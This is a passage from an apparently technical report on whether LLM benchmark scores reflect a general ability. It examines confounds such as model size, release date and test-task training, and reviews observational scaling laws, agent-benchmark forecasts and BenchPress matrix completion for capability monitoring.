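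Controlling for size couldn't refute the deep explanation. If larger models score higher because size increases one general ability, removing the effect of size also removes some of the differences in that ability. Similarly, removing the effect of age from schoolchildren's test scores lowers the correlations between subjects, even though older children really are better at reading and arithmetic.

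Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text, so two models of the same size can differ greatly in compute. Kearns controlled only for parameters, so some of the remaining correlation of 0.48 may come from differences in the amount of training text.

### Release date

Release date combines many causes, including larger budgets, better data and better training methods. If scores on two benchmarks both rise over the years, they will correlate across models of different ages, even if progress on one has nothing to do with progress on the other. Here are made-up scores for six models:

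| Model | Year of release | Law score | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| C | 2024 | 50 | 40 |
| D | 2024 | 40 | 50 |
| E | 2025 | 70 | 60 |
| F | 2025 | 60 | 70 |

In each year, the model that is better at law is worse at coding, so the correlation within a year is −1. It is +0.60 across the four models from 2023 and 2024, and +0.83 across all six. Researchers who studied only the 2025 models would conclude, correctly for that sample, that developers have to trade performance in law against performance in coding. Researchers who studied all three years would find a strong general factor, which would also be correct for their sample.

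Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data. METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test, which produces high correlations. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

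Krakauer estimated how much of the general factor comes from release dates. For each of his five core benchmarks, he fitted a straight line through the scores over time and measured how far each model scored above or below it. Release date explained between 47% of the variance in scores (for GSM8K) and 72% (for GPQA Diamond). But the distances from the line were positively correlated for all ten pairs of benchmarks, with a mean correlation of 0.71. The first component explained 77% of the variance in these distances, compared with 90% for the original scores, and still passed parallel analysis. So models that scored well for their release date on one benchmark usually did so on the others.

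The mean correlation fell from about 0.875 in the original scores to 0.71. The formula used for size gives a rough estimate that date accounts for 0.57 of the original 0.875, or about two thirds. A straight line may not remove the whole effect of date, because progress accelerated around the middle of 2024. The remaining third also includes any effect of size among models released at about the same time.

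#### The general factor by period

Krakauer also analyzed shorter periods separately, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He interprets this as the rise and fall of the general factor. In 2023, developers all built larger models and trained them on more data, so their models improved at everything together. Later they began to specialize, for example in coding or in models that reason at length before answering. If he is right, the general factor was strong partly because developers made similar choices, as in the contingent world.

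The last period has too few models to support that conclusion. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models on these four benchmarks, the first component reached 64% in 5% of shuffles. With four models, the first component would average about 60% even if the benchmarks were unrelated. The result is equally weak evidence that the general factor has disappeared, because a correlation of 0.43 between two benchmarks in a sample of four is compatible with a true value from about −0.9 to almost 1. Krakauer calls the finding descriptive.

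He puts more weight on the decline between the two middle periods. With GPQA Diamond added, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77%, based on seven models in each period. He argues that release dates can't explain this, because the models in each period came out close together. But the average score also rose from 59% to 80%. As models approach the maximum score, the differences between them shrink, and noise accounts for more of the remaining differences. The correlations could therefore have fallen without any developer specializing.

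The range effect is also visible in Krakauer's results. When he added models to a growing pool in order of release, instead of analyzing each period separately, the first component's share of the variance in the four benchmarks never fell below 90%. The pool still contained the weak early models, so inconsistencies in the newest models' scores across benchmarks made little difference.

### Shared training data

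Developers train nearly all language models on overlapping collections of internet text, which Krakauer mentions as a possible cause of the correlations. But text that all the models share can't explain why some score higher than others. Training data can produce a general factor only if models differ in its amount or quality and those differences affect scores in many subjects at once.

A large collection of web pages contains law, mathematics and programming together, so a developer who collects more pages or removes more low-quality text will probably improve a model's scores in all three. Neither Kearns nor Krakauer measured data quality, so its effect is part of the correlation that remained after they controlled for size or date.

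One way to hold most of the training data constant is to compare models with the same ancestor. Developers often train an existing base model further, and every model they make from it inherits its size and original training. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) uses this shared ancestry to look for causes. It treats benchmark scores as weighted sums of a few factors, controls for the base model as a common influence on those factors, and examines which factors affect which.

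Jin and colleagues infer an order that runs from general problem-solving through following instructions to mathematical reasoning. If this is correct, better general problem-solving should improve mathematics, but extra training in mathematics alone would not improve the other two abilities. Real models would then fall between Burnham's two worlds, because only some improvements would carry over to other abilities.

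The inferred order depends on the assumptions of the causal model, including that scores are a linear function of the factors. The most direct test would be to change one ability through training and measure the others. Jin and colleagues used existing scores because extensive retraining is too expensive.

### Training for the tests

The contingent explanation is that developers prepare their models for many tasks at once. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study this practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* and call it training on the test task. A developer might train a model on many multiple-choice science questions before it takes a multiple-choice science exam. This differs from contamination, where the model has seen the exam itself, and the three researchers don't regard it as misconduct.

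Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that one family of models may seem better than another only because its developer prepared it more. To correct for this, they fine-tuned all the models (gave them a further, usually short, round of training) on the same relevant data before testing them. After the correction, cases where an ability seemed to appear suddenly in larger models mostly disappeared, including, they report, cases that the choice of scoring rule can't explain.

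Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the approach to a whole table of scores in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They gave 61 models the same fine-tuning for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. In ordinary tests, benchmarks often rank models differently, even when they are supposed to measure similar skills. After the fine-tuning, the rankings agreed much more closely, and Zhang and colleagues describe the score matrix as essentially rank one.

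In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) found two factors in a partly filled table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. All the benchmarks load on the first factor in the same direction. The second separates long documents and coding from web research and competition mathematics. Citing Zhang and colleagues, they relate this second factor to task preparation, which suggests that smaller factors partly reflect what developers trained their models for.

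The experiment also counts against the simplest contingent explanation, that the general factor exists only because some developers prepared their models for every benchmark and others did not. In that case, preparing all the models equally should have weakened the factor, but almost everything except the factor disappeared. Its main cause must therefore be something that a round of fine-tuning doesn't equalize, such as size, training compute or the quality of the original data.

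That cause need not be a single ability. In Thomson's example, models with more of the 1,000 skills would also do better on every test. Size alone could produce one dimension, especially within a model family, whose members often differ mainly in size. Fine-tuning equalizes only preparation for a particular test, not the years of effort a developer may have put into mathematics or coding.

A low score can mislead people who monitor AI capabilities, because the model may have been poorly prepared for the test but still have the potential to do well. If a model does badly on a biology benchmark but well on everything else, further training might raise its biology score quickly. When developers release a model's weights, anyone with enough skill and computing power can do that training.

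*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to equalize preparation without a separate training set. Each model trains on one example from the benchmark, then practices on the remaining questions, which also serve as the final test. Before this practice, the models ranked quite differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of math word problems. Afterwards, the rankings were much more consistent. The models presumably already had much of the necessary skill but were unfamiliar with the form of the task. Both benchmarks test mathematics, so the result is not evidence that practicing mathematics improves performance in law or biology.

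### Does reinforcement learning carry over?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that led to success more likely. Developers use it heavily in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. In the deep world, training on those subjects would also improve the model's legal reasoning and biology. In the contingent world, developers would have to create practice tasks for each field they care about.

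A controlled experiment could distinguish the deep world from the contingent one. Researchers would train copies of one model by reinforcement learning, each in a different domain, and then test every copy in all the domains. Each copy should improve in every domain in the deep world, but only in the domain it practiced in the contingent world. Size, original data and ancestry could not explain differences between the copies, because the copies would share all three. The researchers would also have to make the copies equally familiar with the test formats, because otherwise a copy could improve in a new domain just by learning to answer in the expected form.

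Ordinary benchmark tables provide only indirect evidence. In Krakauer's last period, the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 did especially well on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and stood out less on tests that depend more on recalling knowledge. This would be consistent with skill at long reasoning carrying over from mathematics to science but helping little with factual recall. However, Krakauer had complete results for only four models from that period, and scores on the older tests were already close to the maximum. Developers may also have trained these models on science questions, which could explain their science scores without any carryover from mathematics.

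Burnham treats the question as open. He also points out that developers can keep improving their models with little carry-over between tasks, as long as they can afford data and computing power for each new task. Progress would then continue across many fields, but developers would have to pay for each gain separately, and progress would slow if investment did.

### When developers change their priorities

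The explanation matters for monitoring because it affects how long the correlations will last. A developer can't easily raise one capability far above the others if the correlations come from a single ability. But if they come from balanced training, they last only as long as developers keep the balance. A company could train a model mainly to find security flaws in software, in which case its general score would understate its hacking ability. Removing virology papers from a model's training data would make the score overstate its knowledge of viruses.

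A straight line fitted to the six made-up models predicts their coding scores from their law scores with an error of at most 13 points. Suppose a developer then spends a year working only on coding and releases a seventh model that scores 60 on law and 100 on coding. The line predicts a coding score of 57, which is 43 points too low. Nobody could tell from the first six models' scores that this could happen, and someone who tests only law would miss the jump in coding.

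## Can capability scores from standard benchmarks forecast harder tasks?

The tests that matter most to a monitor often take far more computing and preparation than a multiple-choice exam. In an agent test, for example, a model works through a long task with tools such as a command line. If scores on both kinds of test mostly reflect the same few factors, a model's results on standard benchmarks should indicate how it will do on the agent test. Forecasting is harder for a task that nearly all current models fail, because the monitor wants to know which future models will succeed.

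### Predicting from training compute

The simplest forecasts use only training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) is the usual baseline. As Kearns presents it, Owen predicts the score b of a model trained with c operations as

b = σ(β log(c) + α)

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, nearly flat at both ends and steepest at 0.5. The analyst fits two numbers, α and β, to models with known scores. α sets where the score begins to rise, and β sets how quickly it rises with compute. Owen found that this curve worked better than a straight line. However, according to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compute predicted the combined score on BIG-Bench, a large collection of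 tasks, but not the scores on individual tasks.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) argue in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that compute is also a poor common scale for models from different developers. In their data, BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, took about 3.9 × 10²³ operations to train and scores 31% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Llama-2-7B scores 44% with less than a quarter of that compute. Phi-1.5 also scores 44%, with about 1/330 of BLOOM's compute, although this figure excludes the compute used to generate its synthetic training text.

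### How an observational scaling law works

Ruan and colleagues avoid this problem by predicting from benchmark scores instead of compute. They assume that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capabilities. Once two models have the same capabilities, however, they should do equally well on a harder task, whichever family they come from. An observational scaling law is a curve that an analyst fits across existing models on this assumption. The method has five steps:

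1. Collect standard benchmark scores for many models. Ruan and colleagues used 77 models from 21 families and eight benchmarks (Kearns counts seven), which cover general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English.
2. Run a principal component analysis on the scores and keep the first three components. Each model then has three capability scores, which together form the list S.
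3. Check that S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute within each family: S ≈ θ log(C) + ν. Here C is the model's training compute, and each family has its own θ and ν.
4. Fit a sigmoid that predicts the harder task from S, using only the weaker models: E = hσ(βᵀS + α).
5. Use the fitted curve to predict the stronger models' results, and compare the predictions with their actual scores.

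In step 4, E is the share of the task that a model gets wrong, and βᵀS is a weighted sum of its three capability scores. The number h is the maximum value of E and allows for guessing. If h is 0.8, even the weakest model gets 20% right. Ruan and colleagues restricted h to between 0.8 and 1, and most fits gave 1.

The first component explained about 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. Ruan and colleagues did not rescale the benchmarks to equal variance, so benchmarks on which models differ widely count for more in these percentages. The first component is a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasizes mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Within each model family, the first component followed the logarithm of compute closely (R² above 0.9), and the other two followed it less closely.

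Step 3 supports the theory, but steps 4 and 5 don't use compute, so the method also works for commercial models whose developers keep their compute secret. However, someone must run the standard benchmarks on a new model before the curve can predict anything about it. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, the analyst must first forecast its capability scores.

### A worked prediction

The following numbers are an illustration. They use the curve that Ruan and colleagues published for unscrambling words, but the models are made up. For simplicity, these models are average on the second and third components, so those terms are zero. Written for accuracy instead of error, the curve is then

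accuracy = σ(6.74 × S₁ − 4.93)

where S₁ is the first capability score and 0 is the average of the models used in the fit. A model with S₁ = 0.70 gives 6.74 × 0.70 − 4.93 = −0.212, and σ(−0.212) is 0.447, so the predicted accuracy is about 45%. The table shows how the prediction changes if the true value of S₁ is 0.1 higher than the analyst thought.

| S₁ | Predicted accuracy | Prediction with S₁ 0.1 higher | Difference |
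|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.4% | 2.7% | 1.3 points |
| 0.70 | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 points |
| 1.20 | 95.9% | 97.9% | 2.0 points |

The same error in S₁ changes the predicted score about 13 times as much in the middle of the curve as at the bottom. A method can therefore look accurate when most test models score near 0% or 100% but still be unreliable for models that are just becoming able to do the task.

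Errors in the curve itself are harder to notice. Suppose a second analyst estimates a slope of 5 instead of 6.74, and the two curves agree at S₁ = 0.10. For a model with S₁ = 0.20, the curve with slope 5 predicts 2.3% and the other predicts 2.7%, a difference too small to detect reliably even with a 500-question test. For a model with S₁ = 0.70, the predictions are 22% and 45%. If all existing models are at the bottom of the curve, analysts can't determine from their scores when the rise will come.

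### Tests on stronger models

Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the curve to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10²² operations) and tested it on the other 30. They also estimated the principal components from the weaker models alone, so the fit used no information about the stronger models. All these models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, so the results are useful as a test of the method.

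#### Tasks called emergent

Some researchers call an ability emergent if small models seem to lack it entirely and larger ones suddenly have it. Ruan and colleagues tested four such abilities: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. On all four, the capability scores predicted the stronger models' accuracy much better than compute did, even though many of the models used to fit the predictions were only slightly better than guessing.

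The curves fitted by Ruan and colleagues suggest why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. They express capability as the compute that a Llama-2 model would need to perform equally well. On this scale, rising from 10% to 90% accuracy takes about 160 times more compute for unscrambling words, but only about six times more for three-digit subtraction. If a study has only five models spread over several powers of ten in compute, the whole rise in subtraction accuracy can fall between two of them and look like a jump. With dozens of models, some have accuracies partway through the rise.

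The subtraction curve has a weight of 39.55 on the third component, compared with 5.98 on the first. In terms of the original benchmarks, its largest weight is on XWinograd, a multilingual set of language puzzles. If a model scored ten points higher on XWinograd and the same on everything else, its predicted accuracy in subtraction could rise from 10% to 77%. These puzzles have no obvious connection to arithmetic, so the weight probably reflects a peculiarity of the weaker models in the fit and may not carry over to other model families.

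The curve matched the stronger models' results less closely on another task that researchers had called emergent, writing words in the International Phonetic Alphabet. Ruan and colleagues suggest that none of their standard benchmarks covers the skills this task requires.

#### Agent tasks

For agent tasks, Ruan and colleagues used instruction-tuned models and their overall scores on two collections, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They set aside the top 10% of models on each, including GPT-4 on both and Claude 2 on AgentBench. Curves fitted to the remaining models, which scored more than ten points lower, accurately predicted the results of the models set aside. HumanEval, the programming test, had the largest weight in both curves.

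This is encouraging for monitoring because it links scores on short standard tests to performance on multi-step tasks. But the forecast was checked on only a few models, and overall scores are easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. When Ruan and colleagues set aside the top 20% on AgentBench instead, the curve somewhat underestimated the stronger models, which is worse than overestimating them when the goal is to spot danger.

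#### Prompting methods

The method can also predict how much a prompting technique will help stronger models. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains worked examples (eight in this study), so the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Self-consistency samples several such answers and takes the most common. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves for GSM8K scores with and without these techniques. The gain from chain-of-thought prompting grew strongly with capability, while self-consistency added less. The curves predicted both patterns in the stronger models, and did so more reliably than compute.

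On BIG-Bench Hard, compute alone also gave reasonable predictions. Ruan and colleagues averaged the scores over all the subtasks, which may have removed noise. This is consistent with Owen's finding that compute predicts combined scores.

#### Predictions made in advance

Publishing predictions before the results exist is the strongest safeguard against choosing a method that happens to fit the data. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B. They report accurate predictions on the four emergent tasks and reasonable ones for the prompting methods, although the predictions for GSM8K without chain-of-thought prompting were somewhat off. Some of these successes were probably easy, because once models can subtract three-digit numbers almost perfectly, any curve that levels off near 100% will predict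 them well.

Three components gave the most reliable predictions across the tasks, even though the second and third together explained only about 17% of the variance in the standard benchmarks. A single general score would have predicted the tasks less reliably.

### Nineteen held-out subtasks

In his held-out test, Kearns used many more models and predicted scores on individual subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard instead of overall scores. To predict each subtask, he extracted five capability scores per model from the other 18, using either principal components, as Ruan and colleagues do, or the factors of his own method. He then fitted the relationship between these capability scores and the subtask score on the 80% of models that did worst on the subtask, and used it to predict the scores of the top 20%. A third method, similar to Owen's, predicted the subtask score from the number of parameters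 alone instead of from compute.

The table shows the mean squared error for the top 20% on a few subtasks and the average over all 19. Kearns measured these errors on logit-transformed scores, so they are not in percentage points.

| Held-out subtask | Kearns's factors | Principal components | Size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins in a table | 0.08 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| Logical deduction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.33 |
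| Web of lies | 4.84 | 5.50 | 7.08 |
| Temporal sequences | 5.88 | 10.09 | 25.29 |
| Average of all 19 | 1.16 | 1.47 | 3.56 |

Both methods based on benchmark scores had a lower error than size on every subtask. The difference between the two methods is much less certain. Kearns's factors did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but a t-test gave a p-value of 0.64, so chance could easily explain the difference in averages. That test treats the two lists of errors as unrelated samples. A more sensitive test, which compares the methods subtask by subtask, still gives a p-value of about 0.18. About 70% of the difference in averages comes from one subtask, Temporal sequences, which requires keeping track of events.

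Prediction accuracy also varies widely between subtasks, which the averages don't show. Temporal sequences and Web of lies (working out who is lying in a chain of claims) account for more than half of the principal component method's total error. The method's typical error on Temporal sequences, measured on the logit scale with a correction for guessing (25% on this subtask), would mean predicting 41% for a model that scores 90%. On Penguins in a table, which asks about facts in a list, the typical error would mean predicting about 87% for a model with the same score. An analyst who had seen only the other 18 subtasks would not have known which of these errors to expect.

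The forecasts for the web of lies task may have failed because most models were still guessing. For the bottom 80% of models, the three methods had almost equal errors (0.48, 0.53 and 0.56), so capability scores explained the results hardly any better than model size did. One would expect this if most of the differences between these models were luck. For the top 20%, where the analyst had to predict the steep part of the curve after fitting the flat part, the errors were about ten times as large.

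Kearns tests the methods on the top 20% of models on each subtask, which probably makes all three look somewhat worse than they would in practice. This group includes models that were lucky on the subtask, so predictions for it tend to be too low. A monitor chooses a model because a developer is about to release it, not because it has already done well on the task. But luck can't explain an error as large as the one on Temporal sequences.

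### Forecasting agents from release dates

Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods for forecasting how the best future models will score on benchmarks. Because these models have no benchmark scores yet, each method starts from either training compute or release date. Two methods predict the benchmark score directly. The other four first predict a general capability score, then convert it to a benchmark score with a sigmoid. The general score is either the first principal component of the other benchmarks or the model's Elo rating, which Chatbot Arena calculates from its users' votes.

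They tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups, and used it to predict the next group. The table gives the typical error for the best models of each period, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

| Starting point | Direct | Through Elo | Through first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |
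| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |

The most accurate method predicted the first component from the release date, with a typical error of about 8 percentage points. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because few models were the best of their period. A separate test covered all the models and assumed the general score was already known. The typical error was 7 points when predicting from the first component, 8 from Elo, 10 from compute and 15 from release date. This supports Ruan and colleagues' main idea, because a new model's other benchmark results predicted performance more accurately than its compute did.

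#### The forecasts for January 2026

For agent tasks, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo, because Elo ratings were available for almost all leading models. They forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (cybersecurity tasks), and RE-Bench (machine learning research engineering). The low forecast assumes a simple scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The high forecast also uses the best published results, which often come from scaffolds designed for the particular test.

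| Test | Low forecast | High forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (human expert = 1) | 0.73 | None |

The 33-point gap on SWE-bench Verified comes from the scaffold, not from the model's general capability score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with the simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use it reached 62%. The model's Elo rating and standard benchmark scores were the same both times. A forecast of what an agent can do therefore needs an assumption about how much work people will put into its scaffold.

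The best score published by January 2026 can't settle whether the forecasts for that date were accurate. The low forecast applies to a particular scaffold with a limit of 50 messages and two million tokens (pieces of text), so a fair check would run the newer models under the same conditions. The high forecast mixes results from many scaffolds. Newer models may also use much more computing per task than the models used to fit the forecasts, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that this could make their forecasts too low. The curves for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench also level off at 100%, which is too high if some tasks have faulty scoring.

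The backtests are therefore the main evidence for the method's accuracy, but some of them tested predictions only about two months ahead, while the forecasts reached almost a year ahead. The central estimate for when agents would match the human experts on RE-Bench, based on eight models, was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval is too wide to help much in deciding when to start testing.

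### What a useful forecast needs

A forecast needs some models that already do better than guessing on the target task. When Ruan and colleagues moved to the harder tests of a newer leaderboard, they left out those on which no model did well enough. For the rest, they had to include stronger models in the fit, because too few of the weaker ones did better than guessing. So standard benchmarks can help predict how quickly a new ability will improve, but they are much less useful for predicting when it will first appear. A monitor can sometimes get around this by giving partial credit or by splitting a hard task into steps, some of which current models can do. The forecast then depends on whether success on the steps leads to success on the whole task.

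An analyst doesn't need many models if they are chosen well. Ruan and colleagues looked for small sets of model families that would give nearly the same curves as all 47 models. Twelve models were enough for the prompting methods, while randomly chosen sets did much worse, even with 16 models. The good sets included weak models, strong models and some trained specifically for programming. Someone who wants to forecast results on an expensive agent test could therefore run it on about a dozen varied models instead of all of them.

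Forecasts also depend on the relation between standard benchmarks and the target task holding for models trained in new ways. Ruan and colleagues found that Phi models, which are trained partly on synthetic text, began to benefit from chain-of-thought prompting at a lower level of compute than other families but then improved more slowly. Training reasoning models by reinforcement learning is a larger change. If it raises mathematics scores more than skill at long tasks, a curve fitted to older models will overestimate how well the new ones perform as agents. The curve will underestimate their performance if developers train mainly on agent tasks.

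To check whether the curve holds for models trained in a new way, the monitor has to run the target test on the first few of them and see how far they fall from the curve. Adding more models of the old kind only makes the old curve more precise. If the new models all fall on the same side, the curve needs refitting. Until there are enough new models to refit it, the errors from earlier backtests will understate the uncertainty.

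## How well do five benchmarks predict the rest?

The forecasts in the last section use a fixed set of standard benchmarks to predict one harder task. Public scores seldom fit this approach, because each developer publishes its own selection of results and a monitor may want to know any of the missing ones. Predicting the empty cells of a table from the filled ones is called matrix completion. Companies that recommend films use it to fill in a table of customers' ratings. BenchPress, by Zeng and Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research, uses it to predict language models' missing benchmark scores.

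Earlier researchers also tried to use a few tests to predict results on many. In 2023, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter chose five Atari games whose scores approximate a program's median result on all 57 games in a standard collection. In the same year, Ye and colleagues studied how well one can predict results on BIG-bench, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos summarize their answer as more than 95%. The Atari researchers had a complete table of scores, whereas most of the scores are missing from the public data on leading language models.

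### The data

Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected scores from release announcements, technical reports and leaderboards. Whenever a source mentioned a model they did not yet have, they looked up that model's own sources. By May 2026 they had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but scores for only 7.6% of the model-benchmark pairs. They merged near-identical versions of models and benchmarks, because otherwise BenchPress could predict one version's score by copying another's. Then they kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with scores from at least eight models.

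This left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of the cells. The average model has 31 scores. The models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so many of the differences between them are very large.

The scores come from different test setups. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, rerunning a test can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and switching testing software can change it by more than 5. Even a perfect model of the abilities involved would therefore miss many published scores by a few points.

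### The evidence for two factors

Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the table as approximately rank 2. Their first argument is based on predicting known scores that they hid. They completed the table with a standard method called Soft-Impute, which puts guesses in the empty cells, finds the closest table of a chosen rank, copies that table's values into the empty cells, and repeats until the values settle. The error on the hidden scores was lowest at rank 2 and rose at higher ranks.

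In a harder version of the test, BenchPress excluded the newest 17 models from the training data and predicted each one separately, using the older models' scores and two thirds of that model's own. Rank 2 again did best on logit-transformed scores, while the first three ranks did about equally well on raw scores.

Held-out error measures how many factors the data can support, which may be fewer than the abilities that exist. Each additional factor requires 217 more numbers, one for each model and one for each benchmark, and there are only 2,604 scores to estimate them from. If a third ability affected only a few benchmarks with little data, including it could add enough noise to make the predictions less accurate.

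The second argument is based on parts of the table that have no gaps. In each of these, two principal components explain more than 90% of the variance.

| Benchmarks | Models | First component | First two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These sub-tables are too small to establish much about 133 benchmarks. Six models can differ along at most five components, so the first two must explain at least 40% of the variance even if the scores are random. With four benchmarks, they must explain at least 50%. The percentages are good evidence for one large component, but they don't show whether there are two factors or three, because explained variance always rises with each added component. Complete sub-tables also consist of popular benchmarks, because many developers report those.

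Zeng and Papailiopoulos interpret the second factor as a division between domains, but it could partly be a division between older and newer tests, which have scores from different generations of models. BigCodeBench and MBPP+, two programming tests from before 2025, are near one end of the factor. Two mathematics contests from 2026, including AIME, and the cybersecurity test CyberGym are near the other.

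### How BenchPress predicts a score

BenchPress works in four steps:

1. Apply the logit transformation to every percentage score s, which turns it into log(s / (100 − s)). Ratings that are not percentages stay as they are.
2. Standardize each benchmark, based on its known scores.
3. Predict each missing score from averages and a rank-2 correction.
4. Undo the first two steps to get a percentage.

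The formula for the third step is

x̂ = μ + (μₘ − μ) + (μ_b − μ) + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

Here μ is the average of all known standardized scores, μₘ is the model's average, and μ_b is the benchmark's average. u₁ and u₂ describe the model, and v₁ and v₂ describe the benchmark. Their products raise the prediction if the model tends to do especially well on tests of this kind and lower it if the model tends to do badly.

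Step 2 has already set every benchmark's average to zero, so μ and μ_b are both zero and the formula reduces to

x̂ = μₘ + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

BenchPress describes each model with three numbers, its average and two corrections, although Zeng and Papailiopoulos write that two numbers largely determine a model's scores. The test that favored rank 2 used Soft-Impute, which has no separate model average, so the test doesn't directly show that two is the best number of corrections to add to an average.

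BenchPress finds the u and v values by alternating least squares. It holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed and calculates the best numbers for the models, then holds those fixed and recalculates the benchmarks' numbers, and so on. The best numbers minimize the sum of squared errors on the known scores plus a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of all the squared u and v values. The penalty keeps the correction small when there is little evidence for it, so the prediction for a model with few known scores stays close to the model's average. BenchPress repeats the calculation from ten random starting points and averages the results.

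#### One cell, step by step

The numbers in this example are made up. A new model has scores on three benchmarks, and BenchPress has to predict a fourth.

| Known benchmark | Score | After logit | Benchmark's average | Benchmark's standard deviation | Standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.11 |
| B | 60% | 0.41 | −0.60 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| C | 30% | −0.85 | −1.20 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

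The model's average, μₘ, is 0.90, so it usually scores almost one standard deviation above other models. Suppose the fitted values are u₁ = 0.5 and u₂ = −0.4 for the model, and v₁ = 0.2 and v₂ = 0.6 for the fourth benchmark. The correction is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.6 = −0.14, and the standardized prediction is 0.90 − 0.14 = 0.76.

If the fourth benchmark has an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.80 on the logit scale, the prediction is 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.76 = 1.01, which converts back to a score of about 73%. An average model would score 60%. Without the correction from the two extra numbers, the prediction would be 75%, so most of the prediction in this example comes from the model's general level.

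### Errors on hidden scores

To test the method, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a random half of each model's known scores and repeated this with different random choices. The median error on the hidden scores was 4.6 percentage points, which equals between one and two of the 30 problems on AIME 2026.

A simpler method, which uses the same logit transformation but predicts the benchmark's average for every model, has a median error of 10.0 points. Its median error relative to the true score is 15.6%, compared with 11.8% for predicting from the model's average alone and 7.8% for BenchPress. BenchPress's correction therefore reduces the relative error by about a third compared with using the model's average alone.

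The comparison covered 84 combinations of transformation and method, including BenchPress. Some regressions were about as accurate as BenchPress, but they left roughly a fifth of the cells blank because too few models had taken both tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also adapted observational scaling laws to their table and got a median error of at least 5.9 points, though they consider that approach better suited to models stronger than any in the data.

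GPT-5.5 also predicted the hidden scores from those of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when it was given the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 when it was not. The names may have let it recall some of the published results, so the second figure is the fairer comparison with BenchPress.

For some decisions, the order of the models matters more than their exact scores. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the completed table ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time. Without that minimum, it ranked them correctly 83.8% of the time. Many of these pairs are easy to rank because the table includes both very small models and the strongest ones of early 2026. Finding the best models is harder. On a typical benchmark, the predicted top 10% included 72% of the models in the actual top 10%.

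### The best five benchmarks

A monitor with a limited budget has to choose a probe set, the few benchmarks it will actually run. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built theirs one benchmark at a time, always adding the one that most reduced the median error across the table. The first five were:

- GPQA Diamond
- Humanity's Last Exam
- Codeforces, a rating for competitive programming
- MMLU-Pro
- ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles

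With these five, the median error was 3.93 points. A cheaper set that replaces three of them had a median error of 4.55 points. It contains GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the programming test Aider Polyglot, MATH-500 and AIME 2026. This set was built by adding one benchmark at a time, and a search through all 53,130 possible sets of five from the list of cheap benchmarks found only a slightly better one, with an error of 4.47. Randomly chosen sets had clearly larger errors, so a monitor's choice of benchmarks matters a great deal.

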